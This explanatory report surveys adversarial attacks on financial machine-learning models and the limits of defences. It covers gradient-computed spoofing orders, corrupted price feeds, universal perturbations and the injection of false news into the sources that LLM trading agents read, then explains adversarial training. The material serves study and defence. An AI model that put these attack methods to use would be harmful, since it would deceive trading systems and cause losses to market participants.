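# Limits of adversarial defences for machine-learning models in high-stakes financial prediction

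## What is an adversarial attack on a market model, and what would count as protection?

Banks, brokers and trading firms use machine-learning models to forecast prices, score loan applicants, flag fraud and, more recently, trade on the news. Such a model learns its rules from past data instead of getting them from a programmer, so someone who deliberately alters the input, often only slightly, can make it produce a wrong output. Computer scientists call the altered input an adversarial example. Researchers showed in 2004 that such inputs could fool spam filters and, about a decade later, image-recognition neural networks, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025), and work on finance came after that.

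Some defences retrain the model on altered inputs, some try to detect or clean the alterations, and some prove mathematically that small changes cannot affect the output. The stakes in finance are high largely because decisions are automated. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes financial models as parts of automated processes, where an output can block a transaction, approve a loan or rebalance a portfolio with little chance for a person to step in.

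### From data feed to order

In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021) built small forecasting models for Ford stock from Nasdaq data of autumn 2019, when a share cost about $9. The data feed carries the order book, the public list of waiting buy and sell orders. Every hundredth of a second, the system takes a snapshot of the ten best buy prices and the ten best sell prices, with the number of shares waiting at each.

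The system then boils the snapshot down to a feature, a number the model can use. Here the feature is the size-weighted average price,

SWA = Σ pᵢsᵢ / Σ sᵢ,

where pᵢ is a price, sᵢ is the number of shares waiting at it, and the sums run over all twenty price levels. One minute of snapshots gives 6,000 of these averages. The price-prediction model (some papers call it the alpha model) reads them and gives one of three answers about the price ten seconds later: up, down, or no significant change. A trading rule turns the answer into a decision, allowing for transaction costs, speed and regulation, and the decision goes out as an order.

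Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2020), in *Taking Over the Stock Market*, condensed 25 minutes of one-minute price records into 17 features, such as recent returns and trends, and had their models forecast whether the price would rise or fall over the next five minutes. Both teams measure an attack by its effect on the forecast. Neither calculates what the trading rule would then have lost, so these experiments do not show whether the attacks would cause financial losses.

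### The formal definition

Write f for the price-prediction model, x for the minute of Ford data and y for the right answer. An attacker adds a change d. The altered input x + d is an adversarial example if

f(x + d) ≠ y, with the size of d at most e.

The limit e is the perturbation budget. For images, it is usually a mathematical distance, such as the maximum change to any one pixel. In a market, it can also be an amount of money. Goldblum and colleagues cap the capital required (the total dollar value of the attacker's orders) at $100,000 in their basic attack. They report the attacker's cost separately. It can be far less than the capital required, because an unfilled order ties up capital but costs almost nothing.

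Suppose the attacker owns Ford shares and wants to sell them at a high price. A wrong forecast of "down" would be useless, so the attacker needs a targeted attack, one meant to produce a chosen answer t, with f(x + d) = t. An untargeted attack, for which any error counts as success, also requires the attacker to know the right answer in order to push the model away from it, and on a market that answer won't be known for another ten seconds.

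The attacker also can't use the usual method of computing a fresh d for each input, because each minute of data is over before the best change to it can be found. Nehemya and colleagues therefore compute a universal perturbation, one fixed d that works on many inputs not yet seen. Their procedure starts with d at zero and runs through batches of past data. When too few forecasts in a batch come out as t, it adds to d the smallest change that fixes this, then shrinks d back if it exceeds e. The attacker can then add the finished d to live data.

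Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals and can calculate which way to nudge each number. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the internals but, under NIST's definition, may be able to query the model and read its answers. NIST also describes a grey-box attack, in which the attacker might know the features but not the parameters. That seems plausible in finance, since Nehemya and colleagues report that more than 80% of price-prediction models use standard technical indicators. An attacker without access to the Ford model can train a substitute on similar market data, compute d on the substitute and rely on transfer, the tendency of an attack built on one model to work on another.

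### Three ways in

The most direct attack alters the data feed. Nehemya and colleagues consider a hacker who intercepts the stream between a broker and one trading system, a dishonest broker, and an honest broker whose systems someone has compromised. The hacker affects only that one trading system, while a dishonest or compromised broker can affect every customer who uses its data. An attacker with access to the feed can change any price in it, as long as the changes are small enough to pass for ordinary data errors. But this requires a break-in or an insider, which is probably the hardest kind of access to get.

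An attacker who places real orders needs only a trading account and capital. The exchange publishes those orders, and they enter the victim's features. If a simplified order book for Ford has 6,000 shares wanted at $8.99 and 4,000 offered at $9.01, the average price weighted by size is $8.998. An attacker who offers another 5,000 shares at $9.01 raises that average to $9.002. The attacker has less freedom than with a corrupted feed, because orders must be in whole shares and other traders may accept them. The attacker also cannot delete other people's orders or change past data. Placing orders with the intent to cancel them, in order to fake supply or demand, is called spoofing, and the United States banned it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

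Publishing text needs least. Some trading systems now hand the whole decision to a large language model, an AI system that reads and writes text. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, study an attacker who has a public account on a platform such as X and nothing else: no knowledge of the model, no broker and no capital. They call the method information injection, which means placing false but ordinary-looking news in the sources a trading system reads. If π is the system's decision, m the market data, x the genuine news and a the false item, the attack succeeds when

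π(m, x ⊕ a) ≠ π(m, x),

where ⊕ means that the false item joins the genuine ones. No distance appears in this formula. The budget is a number of posts. The missing capital matters later, though, because an attacker who wants to profit from the victim's trade, and not merely to cause it, needs money and a broker after all.

### When the attack changes the right answer

The formal definition came from image recognition, and it assumes that a small change to an input leaves its true class the same. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues give this as the reason for allowing only small changes. A picture of a cat with a few altered pixels still shows a cat, so a model that changes its answer must be wrong.

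The standard definition of an adversarial example assumes that no change within the allowed budget alters the true label, which for images is whatever people say it is. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when this assumption fails. Changing 20 pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, and a model trained to ignore changes of that size will still answer 3. The researchers tested a model with a certified radius, a distance within which its output provably cannot change. The guarantee covered 87% of test images. When they altered images within that radius to change what people saw, the guarantee still held, but the model agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by an automated method and 12% of those altered by hand.

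On a market this is the ordinary case, because real orders move prices. Cont, Kukanov and Stoikov (2010), in *The Price Impact of Order Book Events*, studied 50 large US stocks over one month. They added up everything that happened at the best buy and sell prices in each ten-second window, counting new buy orders as positive, new sell orders as negative and cancellations with the opposite sign. This order flow imbalance, OFI, explained 65% of the variation in price changes on average. In their simplified model of the book, the price change in ticks (one tick is one cent) is about

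ΔP = OFI / 2D,

where D is the number of shares waiting at each price. Put the attacker's 5,000-share sell order into a Ford book with D = 5,000, and the midpoint between the best buy and sell prices falls by half a cent. In a book a tenth as deep the same order moves it ten times as far. So the order lifts the average that the model reads while it pushes the real price down. If the right answer was "no significant change" before the attack, it may be "down" afterwards, and a model hardened to stick with its original forecast would now be wrong.

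It is less certain how far this goes in practice. The 65% describes orders and prices moving together within the same ten seconds, and it drops to between 35% and 60% when the researchers leave out the events that changed the best price. An order that the attacker places and cancels within the window also nets to zero in their sum, so a spoofer's lasting effect has to come from other traders reacting in between. There is some evidence that they would. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained a network on cryptocurrency orders to predict how a new order of a given size, at a given distance from the best price, shifts the range of likely price moves. By its estimates, 31% of large orders could have spoofed the market, whether or not the people who placed them intended to.

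The problem mostly doesn't show up in experiments on recorded data. The simulator of Goldblum and colleagues adds the attacker's orders to historical snapshots and removes them once a trade takes place at their price, but all other traders act as they did in the historical record. Because they cannot react to the attacker's orders, the right answer cannot change.

The definition fits a corrupted feed much better. The false prices never reach the real market, so the right answer doesn't change, at least until enough deceived systems trade on them. The definition is harder to apply to false news, which can move the real market. Wang and Saxena recount that when hackers posted on the Associated Press account in 2013 that explosions had injured Barack Obama, the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes. A model that used the post to forecast a fall would have been right for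 those three minutes. Wang and Saxena avoid having to define the right answer by comparing each decision with the one the system makes on genuine news alone.

A better measure of distance would probably not rescue the image definition. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance which always respects the true label is as hard as solving the original task. For Ford, that would mean knowing how the price responds to every possible set of orders, which would leave little need for a forecasting model. Smallness may also be the wrong thing to measure. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that many real attackers need only an input that looks genuine, however far it is from some original. Nobody watching Ford's order book has an untouched copy to compare it with.

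### What a defence has to show

In the rest of this report, a defence counts as reliable if it keeps the attack success rate low against an adaptive attacker, at a stated false-positive rate and a stated loss of clean accuracy. Leaving out any of these conditions could make an unsafe defence appear safe.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the change a study counts as success, and that definition varies between studies. Nehemya and colleagues count every input that the model labels with the target answer, including those it would have labelled that way anyway. On their balanced test sets, a model that forecasts "up" half the time would score 50% with no attack. Goldblum and colleagues count only inputs that the model had classified correctly and that did not already belong to the target class. Wang and Saxena count any change of action or quantity. Whether a rate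 is low also depends on how often the attacker can try. If each false post has an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of twenty works is 64%.

The false-positive rate is the share of genuine inputs that the defence wrongly flags or blocks. A filter that blocks every input stops all attacks, but it also stops all trading. If a system makes one forecast a minute through the 390-minute US trading day, a defence with a 1% rate wrongly flags or blocks about four genuine inputs a day. Carlini and colleagues ask for the whole curve of how accuracy on ordinary data falls as a filter gets stricter, and Wang and Saxena likewise want defences compared at the same false-positive rate.

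Clean accuracy is the share of correct outputs on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy is the share on inputs that an attacker has altered. An image classifier that is right 95% of the time can lose three percentage points and still be useful. Goldblum and colleagues' best Ford model was right 36.6% of the time, and guessing among three answers gives 33.3%, so the same loss would remove nearly all of its advantage.

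An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Carlini and colleagues take this assumption from Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires, at a minimum, that the attacker know the model's architecture and training algorithm and be able to query it. Whether an attacker could query a trading firm's model is debatable, because the firm does not rent it out, but an outsider might still infer something from the orders the firm places.

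Gilmer and colleagues explain why stopping a past attack proves little. Any attack procedure that ignores the defender's model produces recognisable inputs, and a defender who has samples can train on them or build a detector for them. Say an attacker spent last month placing one fixed pattern of Ford orders. The defender labels those minutes, trains a filter and catches nearly all of them. The attacker then computes a new pattern that fools both the forecast and the filter, and last month's samples are of little use against it. Even researchers who set out to test against adaptive attackers like this one often use attacks that are too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences whose developers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks.

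Easy tests are still useful because failing one is informative. When Nehemya and colleagues tested defences for their trading models, they assumed that the defender already knew the exact perturbation and that the attacker could not adjust it, an assumption they call unrealistic. Doing well under those conditions would have shown very little, but a defence that did badly would be unlikely to work against an attacker who could respond.

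## How well do attacks on trading models work, and how realistic are they?

Attacks on price-forecasting models work very well in experiments. An attacker who knows a model's internals can overturn most of its correct forecasts by placing a modest value of orders. An attacker who can alter the data feed can make the model produce a chosen forecast 90% of the time by changing prices by 0.02%. It is much less clear whether anyone could repeat this in a live market and profit from it.

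### Computed orders in the Ford order book

Goldblum and colleagues trained three models on each of three stocks (Ford, General Electric and Nvidia). They used the first hour of trading on 16 days for training and tested the models on the next four days. The linear model multiplies each of the minute's 6,000 averages by a weight and adds up the results. The feed-forward network passes the averages through four layers of 8,000 artificial neurons, and the recurrent network reads them in order while keeping a running memory. All nine models beat guessing, but by less than four percentage points.

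The attacker starts with one recorded minute and knows the right answer for it. A program calculates the gradient, which shows how much each extra share, at each price and moment, would raise the model's error. The program then adds shares where they would raise the error most, rounds to whole numbers and repeats, up to 200 times. It stops when the model gives a wrong answer or when the orders exceed the $100,000 limit.

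For comparison, the researchers also placed orders at random, worth more than $2 million each time. The table shows changes in percentage points and the average capital for successful computed attacks.

| Stock and model | Accuracy | Change with random orders | Change with computed orders | Capital for computed orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, linear | 34.7% | −0.3 | −18.0 | $26,808 |
| Ford, feed-forward | 36.6% | −3.4 | −29.3 | $24,055 |
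| Ford, recurrent | 36.4% | −0.9 | −14.6 | $10,340 |
| General Electric, linear | 36.4% | −1.4 | −16.9 | $34,513 |
| General Electric, feed-forward | 36.9% | −3.2 | −27.0 | $23,853 |
| General Electric, recurrent | 35.7% | −2.6 | −15.1 | $12,580 |
| Nvidia, linear | 34.2% | +3.3 | −5.2 | $53,805 |
| Nvidia, feed-forward | 35.7% | −1.3 | −8.1 | $49,556 |
| Nvidia, recurrent | 37.1% | −1.2 | −1.6 | $5,327 |

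On Ford, the attack cut the feed-forward network's accuracy from 36.6% to 7.2%, overturning about 80% of its correct forecasts, with orders that made up only 0.4% of the shares in the book. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that their models resist noise but not cleverly placed orders. The attack did do more damage than random orders, but even the random orders erased this network's entire advantage over guessing.

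The recurrent networks are probably less robust than they look. The researchers suspect that these networks' gradients give the attacker poor directions, because orders computed on a different model fooled the recurrent Ford network more often than any other.

Nvidia was much harder to attack. A share cost about $180, against $9 for Ford, and the stock had roughly a fifth of Ford's trading volume. Because its order book was thin, each extra share moved the weighted average by a relatively large step. The attack depends on many fine adjustments, which are lost in rounding to whole shares. The capital limit also allowed about 11,000 Ford shares but only about 555 of Nvidia. Goldblum and colleagues believe that forecasts for stocks like this are more robust. They may be overestimating that robustness, since a method that searched directly over whole numbers of shares might do better than one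 that rounds.

The researchers say this attack poses no real security threat, because the attacker would have to know the future and have a copy of the rival's model. They therefore also computed universal perturbations for Ford stock, which are fixed schedules of orders. These fooled the models in 9.5% to 40.5% of cases, with orders that made up about 1% of the order book.

The researchers counted only forecasts that were correct before the attack, so those percentages cover only about a quarter of all minutes. Orders computed on the feed-forward network fooled that same network in 36% of those minutes, or about one in eleven of all minutes. The attacks may also have changed forecasts that were already wrong.

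### Spoofing as a hand-made version

Traders made such alterations by hand long before anyone computed them. *Learning Unfair Trading* (2015) gives a simple example of spoofing. A trader who wants to buy first places a large sell order that they don't intend to complete. Other traders see the extra supply and the price falls. The trader then cancels the sell order and buys at the lower price.

Fabre and Challet explain that spoofers rarely place fake orders at the best price, because somebody might accept them. They place them deeper in the book, far enough away that they will probably not fill but close enough to influence other traders. Goldblum and colleagues found a similar pattern in the orders their program computed, although they had not programmed it to imitate spoofers. In one example, the orders were mostly at the edges of the book. Their universal attack for a "down" forecast was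 also easy to interpret. It placed sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders, which made the average appear to be losing momentum.

Spoofing orders have been described as naive, hand-made adversarial perturbations. The resemblance makes the threat more believable, since spoofing was enough of a problem for the United States to ban it. Computed perturbations could also be harder for a regulator to notice because they need so few shares. But a trader who places computed orders with the intent to cancel them is still spoofing and faces the same penalties.

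### A fixed change to the price feed

Nehemya and colleagues gave their attacker access to the data feed instead. They used one-minute prices of S&P 500 stocks from September 2017 to February 2018, and their three neural networks were right in about 66% to 68% of test cases. The attacker computed each fixed change from only 120 samples, taken from three trading days in early January, and added it to data from the following six weeks. The change averaged about 0.02% of the share price, or less than four cents for a group of stocks priced at around $141.

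The attacks always aimed to make the networks predict "up". Across five stocks, the networks did so more than 92% of the time on average, while random changes of the same size moved the rate by no more than two points. The test sets were balanced, so about half the forecasts would have been "up" without an attack, and the attack accounts for the other forty points or so. A second measure, meant to capture flipped forecasts, is consistent with this. In a test on fifteen stocks, it was 40% to 44% for the attack's computed changes and 16% to 18% for random ones.

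The effect faded gradually over the six weeks, except in the week of 2 to 8 February 2018, when the market fell sharply several times and the attack did worse than in any other week. The researchers had balanced the rises and falls for that week too, but the 25 minutes of prices before each forecast still reflected the falling market. A change computed on calm days could not always outweigh that. They did not test the opposite change, designed to produce "down", which might have worked unusually well. Even so, an attacker could not rely on a change computed earlier to work in a crash, when a wrong trade may cost the most.

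### Bending a longer forecast

A forecast of "up" or "down" can flip simply because the model was nearly undecided. In *Targeted Manipulation*, Luszczynski (2025) instead attacked N-HiTS, a neural network that forecasts a whole price curve by adding together forecasts made at several time scales. It reads 100 days of prices and forecasts the next 20. Luszczynski trained it on up to ten years of daily prices for 360 S&P 500 stocks and kept 72 others for testing.

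To make the curve rise or fall as the attacker wishes, Luszczynski built its slope into the attack. If the forecast runs from (x₁, y₁) to (x₂, y₂), its slope is

m = (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁),

and the attacker looks for the altered prices that minimise

loss = c·e^(−tdm).

Here t is +1 for a rising forecast and −1 for a falling one, and the constants c and d set how heavily the formula penalises a slope in the wrong direction. The program repeatedly nudges each day's price to lower the loss, and cuts back any change larger than 2% of the stock's median price.

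With that limit, the average slope doubled from 3.4 to 6.8 cents a day. The version that aimed for a falling forecast reduced the slope to about zero. Even a limit of 0.5% raised the slope by 30%. Meanwhile, the average forecast error grew only from $2.15 to $2.26. A standard attack that aims only to increase the error raised it to $3.38 but left the slope almost unchanged. So a trader who monitored only the size of the errors could easily miss an attack on the trend.

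Luszczynski's undergraduate project tested one model, in a white-box setting. The program adjusts all 300 days of prices together, so its changes to early prices depend on later ones. The 2% change to prices is a hundred times the change that Nehemya and colleagues used. Daily prices of S&P 500 stocks are public, so anyone who compared two sources would see the difference. Luszczynski suggests malware that alters the prices inside the victim's own software, after any checks have run, but an intruder with that much access could probably replace the forecast itself.

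### General-purpose forecasting models

Time-series foundation models are a recent type of large network, trained on data from many fields, that can forecast a new series without further training. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked six of them. When the attacker could use gradients, the error of one model, TimesFM, grew by 15 to 49 times its original size, depending on the dataset.

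The same attack left three other models with errors at most 2.6 times the original. When the attacker could only try small changes and keep those that worked, TimesFM's error grew by one to four times its original size, which is still a large increase for an attacker with no knowledge of the model's internals.

The eight datasets cover subjects such as electricity, weather, traffic and sales, and none is financial. The perturbation budget depends on how much each series varies, so it is not comparable with 0.02% of a share price. Two findings may still matter for trading. Lengthening the input from 128 to 512 points improved ordinary accuracy but increased the error under attack more than sevenfold. The models were also most sensitive to the last few points before the forecast, which an attacker on a live market has the least time to alter.

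These models also perform badly when their data is accidentally damaged. In the *TS-Fault* (2026) benchmark, TimesFM and two similar models ranked near the top of 21 forecasting models on clean data, but their errors grew the most when faults disrupted the structure of the data. A plausible reason is that they depend on patterns learned from other data, such as regular cycles, and cannot adapt when those patterns disappear. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026), a study of energy forecasting, also mentions a query-only attack, which needs no gradients, on forecasters built from language models. A trading firm therefore seems unlikely to solve the problem by switching to a larger forecasting model, though these experiments would need to be repeated on price data.

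### Getting access in time

Researchers disagree about how easily an attacker could reach a data feed. Nehemya and colleagues treat a break-in or a dishonest broker as realistic. Ataiefard and Hemmati (2023), in *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents*, call the main exchange systems "very safe and almost unreachable from outside", and have their attacker trade in the market instead. Both views may be correct, because a well-protected exchange can supply data to a poorly protected broker. The feed attack would then mainly threaten the customers of such brokers, since a large firm that takes its data straight from the exchange doesn't rely on a broker for it.

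Even an attacker inside the feed cannot give the same moment several different values without visibly rewriting the past. A forecasting system reads a sliding window of data, so it uses the price at 10:05 in the forecast made at 10:05, again in the one made at 10:06, and so on. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) points out that most attacks on forecasts compute a separate change for each window, which gives the same moment contradictory values. The paper instead allows only one change per moment, of up to 10%. On data from electricity transformers, its best white-box attack raised the average squared error by 11%.

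The fixed change to stock prices seems to have the same weakness. It is a pattern for a 25-minute window, and it fits the forecast made at the end of that window. For it to fit the forecast one minute later, every value would have to move one place along, but the victim has already received the old values. Nehemya and colleagues tested separate samples, not a continuous stream, so their 92% probably applies to single, well-timed forecasts, and control over a whole day of trading would be harder. A schedule of Ford orders likewise best fits the forecast made as the schedule ends.

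Attacks are weaker when they must work in real time, but they are still possible. *INTARG* (Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that stores little past data and targets the moments when the model is confident and the expected error is largest. It multiplied the forecast error by up to 2.42 while altering fewer than 10% of time steps.

Speed matters more to an attacker who places orders. Nehemya and colleagues doubt that this approach would work on heavily traded stocks, because the order book may have changed completely by the time the orders are ready. Computing a schedule in advance avoids most of that delay, leaving only the time an order takes to reach the exchange. In the simulated market of *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023), this takes 21 to 399 microseconds for fast traders, and far less for a spoofer whose computer is at the exchange. The Ford snapshots are 10,000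 microseconds apart, so a professional firm could probably keep to the schedule, though a person with an ordinary brokerage account probably could not.

### Markets that react

In simulated markets, unlike the recorded Ford data, other traders can respond to the attacker. The simulated market in *Learning Not to Spoof* contains 1,000 slower traders, who trade on their own valuations, and ten fast ones, who predict prices from the order book. Over 1,160 simulated days, spoofing harmed the fast traders and was profitable under a wide range of settings. It helped the slower traders a little, probably because the fast ones could no longer exploit them. Smaller fake orders drew less response and earned the spoofer less, so an attacker who keeps orders small enough to escape notice may not make a profit.

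Miot (2021), in *Adversarial trading*, tested computed orders in a simulation with 40 investors and one market maker, a trader who always offers both to buy and to sell. The attacker does not know the market maker's rules, so it trains a substitute model on the public order book and places small orders computed to mislead that substitute. Over a million rounds of trading, the market maker's median profit fell to 92% of its normal level. Random orders lowered it to 95%, so most of the damage came from having extra orders in the book.

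Ataiefard and Hemmati report much greater harm. Their attacker is a trading program that learns by trial and error, and its reward depends on its own money and on how far it changes the victim's decisions. It cut the profits of a basic trading program by 139%, so that program made a loss. A more elaborate program lost 94% of its profits, and software from an industrial partner lost 86%. The industrial result is notable because the other experiments attack only models that researchers built or downloaded. But the attacker is given the victim's inputs and decision at every step. Ataiefard and Hemmati say many trading platforms make such decisions public, but an order book usually does not show who placed an order, so on most exchanges the attacker would have to guess which orders were the victim's.

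The quality of the models is another reason for doubt. Goldblum and colleagues chose simple models as a test bed and do not claim that trading firms use similar ones. A model that barely beats guessing is probably close to undecided on most inputs, so a small change to the input can flip its answer. A firm might trade only when its model is confident, and confident forecasts might be harder to flip. Nehemya and colleagues report far higher accuracy for their networks, at 66% to 68%. But according to Goldblum and colleagues, profitable price models usually beat simple baselines by only a few points, so the high accuracy may mean that the test was easier than real trading. More accurate models are also not necessarily safer. On both Ford and General Electric, the feed-forward network was more accurate than the linear model and lost more accuracy under attack.

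### From a wrong forecast to a profit

An attacker earns nothing just by causing a wrong forecast. Suppose a corrupted feed makes one trading system expect Ford to rise, and the system buys. The attacker gains only if they sell to the system at a raised price or if the system's purchases push up the market price, and one small customer's purchases would hardly move it. An attacker who corrupted a broker could do more, because the same false prices would reach many customers at once. Nehemya and colleagues also found that a change computed to fool one network fooled the others they tested.

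Simply hurting the victim is easier, but the harm may be limited. When rises and falls are equally common, a system that always forecasts "up" is right half the time. The victim loses its advantage and still pays transaction costs. To cause heavy losses, the attacker would have to attack when the price was about to fall, which requires a good forecast.

Estimates of actual losses are scarce. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Gallagher and others that altered stock prices by amounts typical of daily volatility. A simulated trader who followed the resulting forecasts lost about $200,000. Zeng and colleagues do not say how much the trader had invested, so the figure is hard to interpret. The alterations also cost nothing, because they existed only in the recorded data.

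An attacker who places real orders risks having them filled. The Ford attack cost less than $1 on average before fees, since orders seldom filled and prices rose about as often as they fell. But a sudden price move that filled $24,000 of orders would leave the attacker with an unplanned position. In Miot's simulation, the attacker lost an average of about 50,000 in the simulation's own currency, and ordinary investors did better with the attacker present. Miot was not trying to build a profitable attacker and says that doing so would take more work.

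### Is there a real case?

These studies all use recorded data or simulations, and none documents a gradient-based attack on a live market. Nehemya and colleagues wrote that they knew of no attacks on high-frequency trading systems that use technical indicators, but they were looking for published methods to compare with their own, not for incidents. The real crimes they list are cruder. Hackers have spread false news, published stolen company information to push down share prices, and broken into brokerage accounts to trade with other people's money.

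The lack of known cases is weak evidence that no one has tried. A change of 0.02% looks like an ordinary data error, and a firm that discovered an attack might keep quiet about it. But criminals can already make money from false news and stolen passwords without training a substitute model or timing orders to a hundredth of a second, so for now most of them have little reason to use computed attacks.

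## How does adversarial training work, and how far has it come?

Adversarial training means training a model on the worst altered inputs that a search can find within a perturbation budget, so that it learns to answer them correctly. Researchers have studied it more than any other defence, and it has stood up to new attacks better than most. Much of that work is on images, though, and even there the best model gets about a quarter of attacked inputs wrong.

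### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training uses a loss L, a number that is large when the model's answer is badly wrong and small when it is right. The training program adjusts the model's weights, written θ, until the average loss over the training data is low. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside this procedure:

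min over θ of the average of [ max over d of L(θ, x + d, y) ], with the size of d at most e.

As before, x is the input, y the right answer, d the attacker's change and e the budget. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the change that makes the answer most wrong while the weights are held fixed. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights so that even this worst change does little damage.

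If the loss stays low for every allowed change, no attacker within the budget can fool the model, whether the attack is targeted or not. But nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large neural network. Mądry and colleagues search for it, so a model that passes their test may still have weaknesses that the search missed, and other methods are needed to prove that it has none.

### The search, step by step

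The usual search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (It actually climbs the loss. The name comes from treating this as descent on the negative of the loss.) For each training input, the program does the following:

1. It starts from a random point within the budget around the input.
2. It calculates the gradient of the loss for each number of the input and keeps only the sign, plus or minus.
3. It moves every number one fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
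4. If a number has now moved further than the budget allows, the program pulls it back to the edge. This is the projection.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
6. It updates the model's weights to lower the loss on the altered input, and goes on to the next one.

A toy price-prediction model has two features, x₁ and x₂, and forecasts "up" when its score, 2x₁ − x₂, is positive. For the input (0.3, 0.2), the score is 0.4, and the price did go up. An attacker may change each feature by at most 0.15. Lowering the score raises the loss, so the attacker should lower x₁ and raise x₂.

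To keep the arithmetic simple, the attack starts from the input itself. With a step of 0.1, it first moves to (0.2, 0.3), where the score is 0.1. The second step leads to (0.1, 0.4), which is outside the budget, so the projection moves it back to (0.15, 0.35). The score there is −0.05, and the forecast flips to "down". Further steps end at the same point. The attack has lowered the score by 0.15 × (2 + 1) = 0.45.

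For any linear score with weights w, the worst the attacker can do is

worst score = ordinary score − e × Σ|wᵢ|.

The damage grows with the sum of the weights' absolute values. In a model with 6,000 inputs, a tiny change to each one can therefore add up to a large drop.

The program then updates the weights. With the logistic loss, a common choice, and a learning rate of 1, they move from (2, −1) to about (2.077, −0.821). The ordinary score rises to 0.459, and the worst allowed change now lowers it by 0.435, to 0.024, so the forecast stays "up" under any allowed change. Real training repeats this over many inputs at once, and an update that protects one input can make another more vulnerable.

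### Why the search needs several steps and a large network

In the toy model, a single step of 0.15 would have found the worst change. A neural network's gradient can change direction along the way, so one big step may miss the worst change. Single-step training takes much less computation, but Mądry and colleagues found that with larger budgets the network learned to handle only the narrow set of changes that one step produces, and had no resistance to PGD.

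This failure is easy to overlook because clean accuracy can stay high. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), an image network trained with a single-step method had 80% clean accuracy but zero robust accuracy at a fairly large perturbation budget. Improved single-step methods reached 30% to 32% robust accuracy but had lower clean accuracy.

To test how reliable PGD is, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The searches found many different changes to each image, but the resulting losses were very similar. The researchers took this as a sign that an attacker who relies on gradients is unlikely to find a much more damaging change. This is good evidence, but it doesn't rule out a few rare changes that do much more damage.

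Adversarial training also needs a large enough network. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some gave the same answer to every input, although ordinary training made the same networks accurate. An attacker can't change such a model's answer, but the model is useless. Anyone who adversarially trains a small price model should check for this, because a model that always answers "up" on a three-way forecast may score only slightly worse than a working one.

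### Results on images

Most tests use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. The attacker can usually change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Mądry and colleagues trained a network with seven PGD steps of size 2. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training, and its robust accuracy was 45.8% against a 20-step white-box attack.

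Attacks computed on other networks did less harm. The target network's accuracy was still 86.0% when the attacker used a copy with ordinary training, but fell to 64.2% when the attacker used a separate copy with adversarial training. A trading firm that keeps its model secret may therefore gain some protection, but an attacker who expects adversarial training can use it on the substitute model too.

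These results have held up in later tests. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, re-tests published models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four white-box and black-box attacks. The network of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04% in this test, less than two points below the original figure. Four other defences on the leaderboard score below 2%.

### The need for more data

By 2018 it was clear that networks could learn to resist attacks on their training images and still fail on new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a network that resisted nearly every attack on its CIFAR-10 training images but classified only 47% of test images correctly under attack.

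They explain this with a simple model in which each class is a cloud of points around its own centre. In the case they study, a single example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. For a fixed attack budget, a robust classifier needs a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the number of features, whatever the training method. A centre estimated from few examples is slightly off in every feature. These errors mostly cancel on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can exploit all of them at once.

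The square root of 6,000, the number of averages in the Ford data, is about 77. This figure can't be used to predict how much more data a Ford model would need, because the theorem's constants are unspecified and order books are much messier than two clouds of points. The need for extra data also depends on how the data is structured. Schmidt and colleagues show that for nearly black-and-white images, such as handwritten digits, rounding each pixel to black or white largely removes this need. There is probably no similar shortcut for average prices.

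Two later papers suggested that this requirement is easier to meet than it had seemed. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) proved that, in the same mathematical model, the extra examples do not need labels. An ordinary classifier can guess the labels, and adversarial training can then use the guesses. Adding 500,000 unlabelled photographs to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy from 55.4% to 62.5%. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Alayrac, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) also found unlabelled data to be a competitive alternative to labelled data.

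This helps less with price forecasting, because the market supplies the label ten seconds later. Relevant history may be scarce, though, since markets change and old data may no longer fit. Carmon and colleagues show in their model that if only half of the extra data is relevant, the defender needs twice as many relevant examples, and so four times as much data in total. Even relevant data can do harm, since *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) shows in a simplified setting that adding more hard examples to the training set lowers robust accuracy.

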